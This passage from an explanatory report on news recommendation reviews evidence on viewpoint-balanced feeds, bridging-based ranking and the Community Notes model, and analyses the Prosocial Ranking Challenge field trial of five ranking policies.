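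The problem is worse in a country with many parties. A party that wants higher welfare spending and much less immigration might end up in the middle of a single scale, next to a centrist party that disagrees with it on both. Replacing one party's article with the other's would change Martin's feed considerably without changing its score. Dividing articles between government and opposition is no better if the opposition includes both the far left and the far right. It is safer to list the main positions on each issue and have people who know the country's politics check the list.

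Software trained on American news also makes more mistakes on news from other countries. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* describes a frame classifier that was right for 67% of American articles but only 53% of articles in Portuguese, where it did especially badly on morality, fairness and quality of life. When the researchers ran it on the news they wanted to recommend, it labelled a third of the articles in a Danish tabloid as about morality and 28% of Brazilian articles as about quality of life, though some of that pattern may be due to classifier errors.

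### Recommending a different frame

The same researchers used these labels to build a recommender that varies the frame. It gives each article the score

score = similarity to what the user has read + λ × similarity in frame

A negative λ lowers the scores of articles with familiar frames. Suppose Martin has read mostly about the fairness of the rent bill. Another fairness article has a content similarity of 1.0 and a frame similarity of 1.5, while an article on the bill's economics has 0.7 and −0.5. With λ at −0.4, the fairness article scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the economics article scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the economics article ranks higher.

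The tests used recorded clicks from a Brazilian news group and the Danish tabloid. Accuracy here is the chance that the system ranks an article the reader clicked above one they didn't, so random ordering would score 50%. The last column is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the frames in a reader's recommendations and those in their history.

| News source | λ | Accuracy | Distance in frames |
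|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | 0 | 78.1% | 68.8 |
| Brazilian | −0.4 | 75.2% | 75.7 |
| Brazilian | −1 | 66.8% | 78.5 |
| Danish | 0 | 61.4% | 63.0 |
| Danish | −0.4 | 59.6% | 66.9 |
| Danish | −1 | 56.3% | 65.5 |

On the Brazilian data, the moderate setting achieved about 70% of the possible increase in variety with a quarter of the loss in accuracy. On the Danish data, the stronger setting was worse on both measures. Danish readers had already seen an average of 11.8 of the 15 frames, so the system had few new ones to show them. Brazilian readers had seen an average of 3.8.

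Choosing articles with a different frame also tended to change the topic. A reader interested in the rent bill might get a crime story instead of a new angle on rent, and the formula doesn't ensure that the new article takes a different political position. The method would be more useful for choosing among articles on the same topic, as a supplement to a rule about stance.

### Recommendations from political opposites

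Earl and colleagues look for opposing views through other readers. Their system works in four steps:

1. A neural network separates the part of each article's description that predicts its political slant from the part that does not.
2. The system averages the political part over the articles a user has read.
3. It measures how far this average is from that of a typical member of each of the nine Pew groups. The nine distances are the user's political coordinates.
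4. It finds the eight users whose coordinates are most opposed to the user's own, then other users who resemble those eight, and recommends articles that these people liked.

They tested it on 1,000 simulated users, whose chances of clicking on each topic and slant came from survey answers. They compared it with a standard recommender that relies on users with similar tastes.

| Measure | Standard recommender | Political coordinates |
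|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a click | 64% | 41% |
| Variety of slant (entropy, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Distance from past reading on the same topic (from 0 to 4) | 1.00 | 1.64 |

The coordinates keep the system from choosing the wrong opposites. When Earl and colleagues picked opposites by comparing users' ratings directly, strongly conservative users got 107 technology articles, all with the most liberal rating. With coordinates, they got 46 technology articles, which were moderately liberal on average.

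Clicks fell by more than a third when every recommendation came from political opposites. If only two in ten did, the average chance of a click would be about 59%, a loss of 7%. Both losses depend on the simulation, which assumes that users click less on opposing articles. The simulation can't show whether real people would read these articles or think differently afterwards.

### Experiments on people

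Much of the hope for viewpoint balance is that it will reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Research on offline contact between groups suggests that meeting opponents should soften people's views, but *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* concludes that this does not appear to happen online.

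The best-known evidence of a backlash comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In late 2017, they offered frequent Twitter users in the US, both Democrats and Republicans, $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups on the other side, though participants weren't told this in advance. Participants could earn more by answering questions about the messages.

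Afterwards, the 316 Republicans who got the offer had moved an average of 0.12 points further right on a seven-point scale of policy views than Republicans who did not. The estimated shift was 0.60 points for those who answered every question about the messages correctly, but only 53 people did so. The 416 Democrats who got the offer moved slightly left, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they note that seeing more politics of any kind might have had the same effect.

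Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, got a more encouraging result from a gentler intervention. In early 2018, he recruited American Facebook users through advertisements, and 37,494 completed a survey. At the end of the survey, some saw buttons for subscribing to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, others saw buttons for four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and a control group saw none. Nobody was paid to subscribe, but 48% of those offered outlets from the opposing political side subscribed to at least one.

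About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey, which measured how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people who had been offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets on their own side. For those who subscribed, Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees. Between 1996 and 2016, the gap in the United States took an average of about two to five years to grow by that much, depending on the survey data used. Political opinions did not change measurably. After people subscribed, Facebook's algorithm showed them fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, which probably weakened the treatment.

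In an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded friends, groups and pages in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants for three months around the 2020 presidential election. The analysis covered 23,377 people.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
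| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarization and the extremity of people's views. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. More than half the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, so reducing content from one side is an inefficient way to add content from the other.

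Yu and colleagues studied YouTube from outside the company by recruiting 2,142 regular users, who installed a browser extension between November 2022 and January 2023. They analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. In one group, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes for two weeks, so that YouTube would treat the user as interested in news. Of every four of these videos, one came from the left, two from the centre and one from the right.

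News rose from 7.9% to 16.4% of this group's recommendations and from 4.5% to 18.7% of what they watched. A week after the videos stopped, news still made up 8.7% of their viewing. The average slant of their political recommendations moved towards the centre, most clearly for conservatives. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, but it made no measurable difference to their viewing. Neither treatment changed affective polarization, political participation or the accuracy of people's beliefs.

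Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube to control every recommendation. In three of their four experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, half the participants got a balanced list, with two videos from each side, and half got a slanted one, with three from the side they had just watched. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

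Slanted lists led people to choose more videos from one side but barely changed their views. The exceptions came from one study on the minimum wage, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence, and whether the videos became more extreme made no difference to their views. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

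### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes.

| Experiment | Length of treatment | Hostility to the other side | Policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 1 month | Not a main outcome | Republicans moved right |
| Levy | About 2 months | Slightly lower | No measurable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
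| Yu and colleagues | 2 weeks | No measurable change | Not a main outcome |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | 23 minutes | No measurable change | Little or no change |

The Twitter and Facebook subscription results could both be right about what they measured, because a person can become more convinced of a policy and less hostile to its opponents. The results do conflict on policy views, and the source and tone of the messages may help explain why. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that the Twitter experiment used opinion leaders while Levy used news outlets. Politicians and activists are more polarized than ordinary voters, and Bail and colleagues suggest that dislike of elites could have made the backlash worse. But none of the five experiments varied only the tone. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports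 few backlash effects even from extreme material, so a harsh tone is at best part of the explanation.

The experiments also differed far more in how much opposing political content they added than a reader would guess from the headline figures. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, participants saw about 55 posts a day from opposing sources in the ordinary feed and 71 in the changed one. If 7% of the extra 16 posts were political, the typical participant saw about one more opposing political post a day, while the Twitter account posted 24 a day. A null result from one extra post a day is weak evidence about the effect of a quota that would add ten.

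The contrast between Levy's groups was also larger than it may appear, because he compared people offered opposing outlets with people offered more news from their own side. His effect on hostility was 0.03 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their experiment could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019, so the difference between the two results is probably not just noise. It could come from the kind of content, since Levy added news, while in Nyhan's experiment Facebook moved every kind of post, including family photographs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later field trial consistent with this explanation, in which adding posts from 95 ideologically varied news sources reduced affective polarization.

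Whether people can choose the content also matters. Levy told the American Economic Association that he had not forced anyone to read anything. His estimate for subscribers covers people willing to hear from the other side, while a compulsory quota would also reach people who were not. But people who can choose may avoid the content altogether. Participants in Liu, Hu and colleagues' study picked videos from their own side more often than chance would predict, even when the lists were balanced.

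Duration explains less than one might expect, since the longest experiment found no effect. None of the five experiments lasted long enough to measure how years of a one-sided feed affect someone, or whether years of a balanced feed might reverse those effects. All five took place in the United States, so they are weak evidence about countries with many parties.

### Less hostility or better-informed readers

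If viewpoint balance is meant to reduce hostility, the evidence for it is weak. The best result is a shift of about one degree on a hundred-degree scale among willing subscribers. Three experiments found no measurable change, and the Twitter study suggests that some versions may harden opinions. A platform with this aim should test whether its own version reduces affective polarization, and drop it if it doesn't.

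The other argument is that people should know the main positions on public questions whether or not this makes them like one another. Democratic theorists have long held that citizens judge better when they have met opposing arguments. If Martin has only read the government's case for the rent bill, he can't tell whether the objections are any good. Reading them may leave him as left-wing and as irritated by the opposition as before, but still help him cast a better-informed vote. On this view, Yu and colleagues' experiment was a partial success, because people saw and watched more varied news.

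This argument has its own weakness, since it is easy to declare success as soon as the posts appear, even if nobody reads or understands them. A fairer test would ask readers, some weeks later, for the strongest reason on each side of an issue and compare their answers with those of people who kept the old feed. Self-reports are not enough, because in Liu, Hu and colleagues' fourth experiment, almost 90% of participants said they had learned something from the videos, whichever sequence they had watched.

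A platform's purpose in balancing viewpoints determines what it should do if a test finds no effect on hostility. A platform that wants calmer politics should try something else, while a public broadcaster with a mission to inform can reasonably continue. Both should decide in advance how much harm would lead them to end the policy. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, planned to stop their experiment before the election if measures of participants' welfare changed much more than expected.

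## Ranking by approval across opposed groups

A feed could meet a viewpoint quota by showing Martin either a careful case against the rent bill or a post calling the bill's supporters idiots. Bridging gives a post a higher score when people on both sides value it, so the careful post ranks first if some of the bill's supporters also find it worth reading.

Aviv Ovadya made the case for this approach in the Ash Center policy brief *Bridging-Based Ranking*. He argues that ranking by engagement rewards divisive behaviour with attention, and that chronological feeds don't solve this because they reward whoever posts most. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) developed the theory in *Bridging Systems*. They define the goal as more understanding and trust between opposed groups, and they don't expect the groups to agree. Martin can approve of a post because it explains the landlords' position well and still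 support the bill.

Approval from people who usually disagree is the sign of bridging that designers have used most, though others are possible. Before the 2013 election, the Australian site YourView gave commenters more credibility if they won support from people who disagreed with them. Polis, a tool for public consultations in Taiwan and elsewhere, groups participants by how they vote and highlights the comments that every group supports.

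Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that viewpoint balance serves the same goal, because it risks a backlash. Bridging doesn't guarantee balance either. If the posts that both sides like all come from left-leaning outlets, a bridging feed will contain nothing from the right.

### Two posts and two winners

Suppose 70% of a platform's users lean left and 30% lean right, and the platform knows what share of each group likes two posts.

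| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the left (70% of users) | 80% | 55% |
| Approval on the right (30% of users) | 20% | 50% |
| Average over all users | 0.62 | 0.535 |
| Approval in the less favourable group | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Ranking by average approval puts A first, with a score of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Ranking by approval in the less favourable group puts B first. The second rule also changes writers' incentives. If every left-leaning user approved of A, its average would rise to 0.76, but its bridging score would stay at 0.20.

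The lower figure alone is a crude score. A dull post that 25% of each group like would rank above A, even though 62% of all users like A. Averaging the two scores avoids this. B then gets 0.52, A 0.41 and the dull post 0.25.

### The Community Notes model

The largest working example of bridging ranks corrections rather than posts. On X, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts each rating as

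rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant for the whole system. The user term, i_u, is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The note term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n, so it raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The model infers these viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without any labels for the sides.

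The model finds all these values together by minimising, over all ratings, the sum of

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on the first three terms is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and a note gets a high note term only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. X shows the note if this term is at least 0.40, marks it as not helpful if the term is −0.08 or lower, and otherwise treats it as needing more ratings.

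For example, suppose 70% of raters have a viewpoint of 0.5, the other 30% have a viewpoint of −0.5, and the constant and user terms add up to 0.2 for everyone.

| | One-sided note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful by the larger group | 95% | 70% |
| Rated helpful by the smaller group | 15% | 70% |
| Rated helpful by all raters | 71% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Note term | 0.31 | 0.43 |

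Only the shared note appears, although slightly more raters liked the other one. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Once the users' values are fixed, finding a note's values amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height at zero gives the note term. For the one-sided note, the line runs from 0.15 to 0.95 and is at 0.55 in the middle. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.35, and the penalties reduce that to 0.31.

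So the note term estimates how a rater in the middle would judge a post, which differs from approval in the less favourable group. With these raters, posts A and B would get nearly equal note terms of 0.27 and 0.28. A platform that says it uses "bridging" should publish its formula, because two reasonable formulas can penalise a one-sided post by different amounts.

### The current version and its results

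X still uses a single viewpoint number and the 0.40 threshold, but it has added other checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists extra models for particular topics and groups of users, and a rule that a note's own viewpoint must lie within 0.5 of zero. The one-sided note would fail that rule too. According to Selvam and colleagues, a note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side. Meta has adopted the same core method and, according to its *Community Notes*, has rolled out notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

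The standard is strict. In X's data up to January 2025, 60% of ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had qualified to appear under a post. Another 88% still needed more ratings or more agreement.

Surveys of Twitter users suggest that the model finds notes with wider appeal. Wojcik and colleagues compared its choices with those of an older rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Democrats found the model's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the older rule's, and Republicans about 10 points more. Despite this larger gain, Republicans were still less satisfied in a later survey, in which only about half of them called the chosen notes helpful, compared with nearly 80% of Democrats.

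### X's pilot on ordinary posts

In June 2025, X began testing the idea on posts that nobody had reported as misleading. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), when a post's early likes look promising, X asks a small group of Community Notes contributors in the United States to rate it. They can also say why they like it, for example because it is funny or brings people together on a divisive subject. X chose some of these contributors for their range of viewpoints, based on their past ratings, and the rest at random.

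In July, posts with good enough ratings began to carry a label saying that people with different perspectives seem to like them. Only people in the pilot could see the label, and X called the algorithm "very basic", according to *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users* (2025). The ratings did not affect a post's reach, so the pilot did not test bridging as a way to rank a feed. X told Social Media Today that the ratings might later help to spotlight posts.

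Agreement between the two sides is also much weaker evidence of accuracy for a post than for a note. People who rate a note are judging whether a correction helps, usually with a source to check, while people may like a post simply because they enjoy it.

### Three ways to find bridging posts

The most direct method is to count actual reactions in each group. However, this measures approval only among the people who saw the post, who may not be typical of their group. If the ranking model showed post B only to the right-leaning users most likely to enjoy it, 50% of them might like it when only 30% of all right-leaning users would. Showing the post to a random sample of each group removes this bias. The standard error of the approval rate is about 11 percentage points with 20 people from the smaller group, and 5 with 100.

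The platform also has to choose which reactions to count, because a post that infuriates both sides attracts comments from both. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, therefore designed a re-ranker that combines the ideological range of a post's audience with the emotions in their responses.

A second option is to train a classifier, a program that labels text, to recognise traits such as curiosity and compassion. It can score a post before anyone has seen it. But it measures how closely the wording resembles examples that annotators gave those labels, and a compassionate post about tenants may still appeal only to the left. People writing posts can also learn to imitate the style, as in "I'm curious how anyone can defend these landlords", which uses the word "curious" without expressing curiosity. Ovadya and Thorburn note that patterns of reactions are easier to use across languages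 than signals based on content.

A platform can also ask a language model to predict how each side would react to a post. This is closer to what bridging requires than a trait score, and it works for new posts. But the predictions depend on the model's picture of left-leaning and right-leaning people, which may be out of date or a caricature. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose 70% of users are on the left and all of them like a post, while everyone on the right dislikes it. A model that expects all users to react like the left is correct for 70% of them but useless for bridging. The platform should therefore check the predictions separately for each group, against reactions from a random sample.

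The methods work best in sequence. A platform can use predictions to choose which new posts to test with both groups, much as a bandit algorithm chooses items for an exploration slot, and then rank the posts by the reactions. All three methods still measure approval or a proxy for it, so only field trials can establish whether a feed full of high-ranking posts makes people less hostile.

### Why simple bridging hides controversial subjects

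In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) examined how bridging would affect 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version could improve the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links on controversial topics.

Both results make sense. Unreliable political sites often please only one side, so a bridging score ranks them low. But a careful article on abortion will also get less approval from one side than a recipe does. "Censors" is a strong word for a lower ranking. The analysis also used recorded links, so it can't show how authors and readers would respond to a live bridging feed. The reduction could still matter a great deal to users who scroll through only the first twenty posts.

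Community Notes has a similar pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by subject, using keywords, and calculated the share that X had published.

| Subject of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Nearly everyone dislikes scams, so opposed groups easily agree on notes about them, while the notes that might be most useful in a political argument are among the least likely to appear. Some of the difference may also reflect worse notes on divisive subjects.

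Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging take topics into account if a platform wants to preserve how well each topic is represented. The simplest way is to rank each post only against others on the same topic. Suppose the less favourable group's approval is about 0.70 for the best pet videos, and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.10 for three posts on the rent bill. A single ranking would fill all ten places in Martin's feed with pet videos. If a composition goal first reserves two places for the rent bill, bridging fills them with the posts at 0.35 and 0.25 and leaves out the most divisive one.

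The designer then has to choose how broad each topic should be. If all of politics counts as one topic, posts about mending roads will outrank posts about abortion. If every bill has its own topic, many topics will have too few posts to choose from.

Ranking within topics also partly answers the complaint that bridging rewards bland content. Ovadya and Thorburn themselves worry about cat memes and "bridging-bait". Pet videos can no longer displace posts about the rent bill, but a vague post saying that everyone deserves a decent home could still outrank one that explains the bill. A separate score for substance would help, based for example on a survey asking readers whether they learned something. Reducing the weight on bridging would also help, since it is normally one of several terms in the total score.

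### Minorities outside the two main groups

Two groups can also agree at the expense of a third. Suppose 60% of left-leaning users and 55% of right-leaning users like a joke about people in temporary housing, but only 5% of people in temporary housing do. A bridging score based only on the left-leaning and right-leaning groups is 0.55, which is higher than post B's. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger and say a platform may need extra limits on the kinds of agreement it promotes.

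Adding the third group would reduce the score to 0.05, but this remedy soon works poorly as more groups are added, because each one gets a veto and small groups supply the fewest reactions. If ten groups all really approve of a post at a rate of 50%, and the platform has 20 reactions from each, the lowest measured rate will average about 33% by chance. A rule against demeaning posts would probably protect very small groups better than including them in the formula.

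People also disagree about more than left and right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this second viewpoint number reduced the prediction error by 6% on ratings not used to fit the model, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3% more.

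The second division, over trust, is closely related to which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also barely divided people on trust, and 11.7% of those that divided them most on trust. Adding a second number to the model would not by itself get the latter group published, because their note terms are low in either version of the model. X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one. Selvam and colleagues add that extra numbers might reflect differences in taste, such as humour or writing style, that notes don't need to bridge.

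The main obstacle for small language communities is a shortage of raters. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X published 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, the Greek rate was 11.7%. A feed has an advantage because the platform can show a post to more people until it has enough reactions from each side.

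### Coordinated voting

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple count of likes, since a thousand votes from one side do little for a note's score. But Selvam and colleagues found that a small coordinated group could push some weak notes over the threshold in the core model.

Organised groups can also try to get a good note removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note, which corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had appeared within about three hours and disappeared after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the removal, but reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

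X now looks for accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It has also added a check developed with Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work for X. The check recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested, and blocks the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Campaigners who send supporters to a note can't choose whom X asks to rate it.

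A platform can apply the same principle to a feed by calculating the bridging score only from the reactions of users it chose to show the post to, and ignoring people who arrived through a link. This makes organised voting harder but doesn't prevent it, because a persistent group can still build up enough accounts that the system selects some by chance.

### Truths that one side rejects

Suppose 85% of the bill's supporters but only 10% of its opponents approve of an accurate post about the 8% rise in rents. Its bridging score is 0.10. A post saying that "the figures are complicated" might get 0.50 and rank higher, so one side's disapproval can keep an accurate post from ranking well.

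*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares the notes system's viewpoint scores with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. It finds that Community Notes systematically leaves polarising content without notes around elections. The notes fail because the two sides disagree, so adding more raters won't solve this.

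Jay Baxter, one of the system's builders, replied in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that people who usually disagree tend to find the same note helpful only when it is very accurate. A note without that agreement has limited power to change minds, he said, though someone might still write a better one. He added that notes do appear on very divisive subjects, often about checkable details such as the real date of a video.

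This is a good reason to be cautious about which notes to publish, but a weaker reason to rank news by approval, because an accurate report can be useful to undecided readers even if committed opponents reject it. It also shows only that agreement is a sign of accuracy, so it can't be used to judge the accuracy of posts on which people disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters more than mutual understanding.

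As with viewpoint balance, a platform can limit the damage by treating questions of fact separately. It could guarantee a place for official voting information and well-sourced reports, then use bridging to choose among opinions on what to do about the facts. Martin would see the 8% figure whatever the bill's opponents thought of it, along with the argument against the bill that its supporters found most worth reading.

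## Field trials of bridging and balanced feeds

Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial on three social networks, during the 2024 American presidential election. They tested whether several kinds of bridging or a more varied supply of news would make people less hostile to the other political side. Three of the five ranking policies came from a competition among researchers.

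### Changing feeds from outside the platform

The trial used a Chrome extension. When a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension intercepted the posts the platform had sent and passed them to the researchers' server. The server could reorder the posts, remove some or add others before the participant saw them. It handled the first 50 posts on X and Reddit, and the first 45 on Facebook in two batches. The control group's posts went through the same server and came back unchanged, so every group had the same delay.

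Stray and colleagues screened about 250,000 people to find enough people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. About 17,000 installed the extension, and the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey. They randomly assigned participants to feeds, with about 2,700 people in the control group and 1,300 to 1,450 on each policy.

The extension ran for about six months, but the new feeds started at different times. Two policies began in early September 2024. The other three began in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. By the last survey, in mid-January, participants had been receiving their new feeds for just under three to about four and a half months.

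### The five policies

*Uprank Bridging* only reordered posts and comments. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit rated each one for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and the average of the six ratings determined its position. The typical post moved about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted points for hostility:

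score = bridging average − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a tenant's furious story about her landlord rates 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for divisive rhetoric and 0.3 for toxicity, and a calm explanation of the rent bill rates 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The first policy ranks the furious story higher. With the hostility penalty, the story scores 0.20 and the explanation 0.35, so the explanation ranks higher.

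*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict what people expect of each party. A language model picked the new posts, and its instructions gave the example of Texas producing more solar energy than California. The posts alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning, and the system chose some based on the user's own views, for example by finding a source the user would agree with that takes a position the user would not.

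*Diverse Approval* is the closest of the five to the bridging described earlier. It replaced every civic post (any post about politics or a social issue) with one that a language model predicted both parties would like. The model rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post, and a post needed at least a 3 for each. If less than 15% of the feed was civic, the system added more such posts. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings against the reactions of real Republicans and Democrats.

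*Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day, without removing any other posts. A quarter of the supply came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The system then picked the posts most similar to what each user had been seeing. It had no target for the mix of viewpoints in any one feed and did not rebalance the posts it picked. Martin's feed could therefore have received mostly left-leaning articles even though the supply was balanced.

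### Results for all five policies together

Stray and colleagues committed in advance to a main test that compared all five policies, pooled, with the control group. Their polarization index combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, about 40 points on a 100-point scale, narrowed by about 1.5 points. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth.

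The 1.5-point figure is less certain than the change in the index, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1. The narrowing came about equally from people feeling slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither change was statistically significant by itself. Whether cooler feelings towards one's own side count as progress depends on the platform's goal.

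People reported slightly worse experiences. An index of their answers to questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something "bad for the world" in the past two weeks fell by 0.038 standard deviations. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The trial found no measurable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Some of these null results are less informative than others. The confidence interval for empathy runs from −0.04 to +0.07 standard deviations, so empathy could have risen by twice as much as polarization fell.

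The paper reports that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X on their computers, so the changes are roughly −7%, −11% and +11%.

But these figures are probably mislabelled. The paper presents them as the effect of all five policies, yet they match the supplement's figures for the two reordering policies alone to within a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five policies' separate results gives −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These averages have the same signs as the paper's figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

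### How the policies compared

Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Policy | Polarization (standard deviations) | User experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
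| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic policy seems to offer the best trade-off, since it lowered polarization without clearly worsening user experience. Add News lowered polarization about as much, but people had worse experiences with it. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones people valued. The first explanation seems better for Add News, since it deleted nothing.

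The order of the five policies could easily change in another trial. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, reports that the team lacks the statistical power to tell them apart. Diverse Approval's small effect on polarization is therefore weak evidence that ranking by predicted approval works worse than the alternatives.

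Diverse Approval's effect on X is harder to dismiss. It reduced time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth, while every other policy increased it. The team says it does not know why the effects on time differ between platforms, and gives no reason for this one. The reason may be that Diverse Approval replaced all of a user's civic posts and drew the new ones from one pool for everybody. Someone who opened X during the election to follow particular commentators would have lost most of what they came for. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts, but no more than a fifth of the feed, and it matched some of the replacements to the user. Facebook and Reddit users may have had fewer civic posts to lose. A trial that varied the share of posts replaced could test this explanation.

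### How far to trust such small effects

With ten primary outcomes, one or two may look significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005 for each. The worsening of user experience would pass, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the fall in polarization would fail, at about 0.02. Other evidence supports the fall in polarization, since all five policies moved the index in the same direction and earlier trials had found similar effects. Still, the evidence that these feeds made the experience slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they made people less hostile.

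The results for time may be less certain than the asterisks suggest. Stray and colleagues calculated their margins of error with a method that uses the many days of data, which they say increases statistical power. A more cautious method would treat each person's months of data as one unit, because the trial randomised people, not days. If the change in a person's daily time on X has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, comparing 1,400 people with 2,700 would give a standard error of 0.33 minutes. That is about four times the one reported, and none of the effects on X would be significant.

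Only 53% of the sample answered either of the two later surveys, and only 3,739 people answered the last one. The drop-out rate was almost the same in every group, which makes serious bias less likely. But the people who stayed had put up with slower pages for months, and they may respond to a feed differently from those who dropped out.

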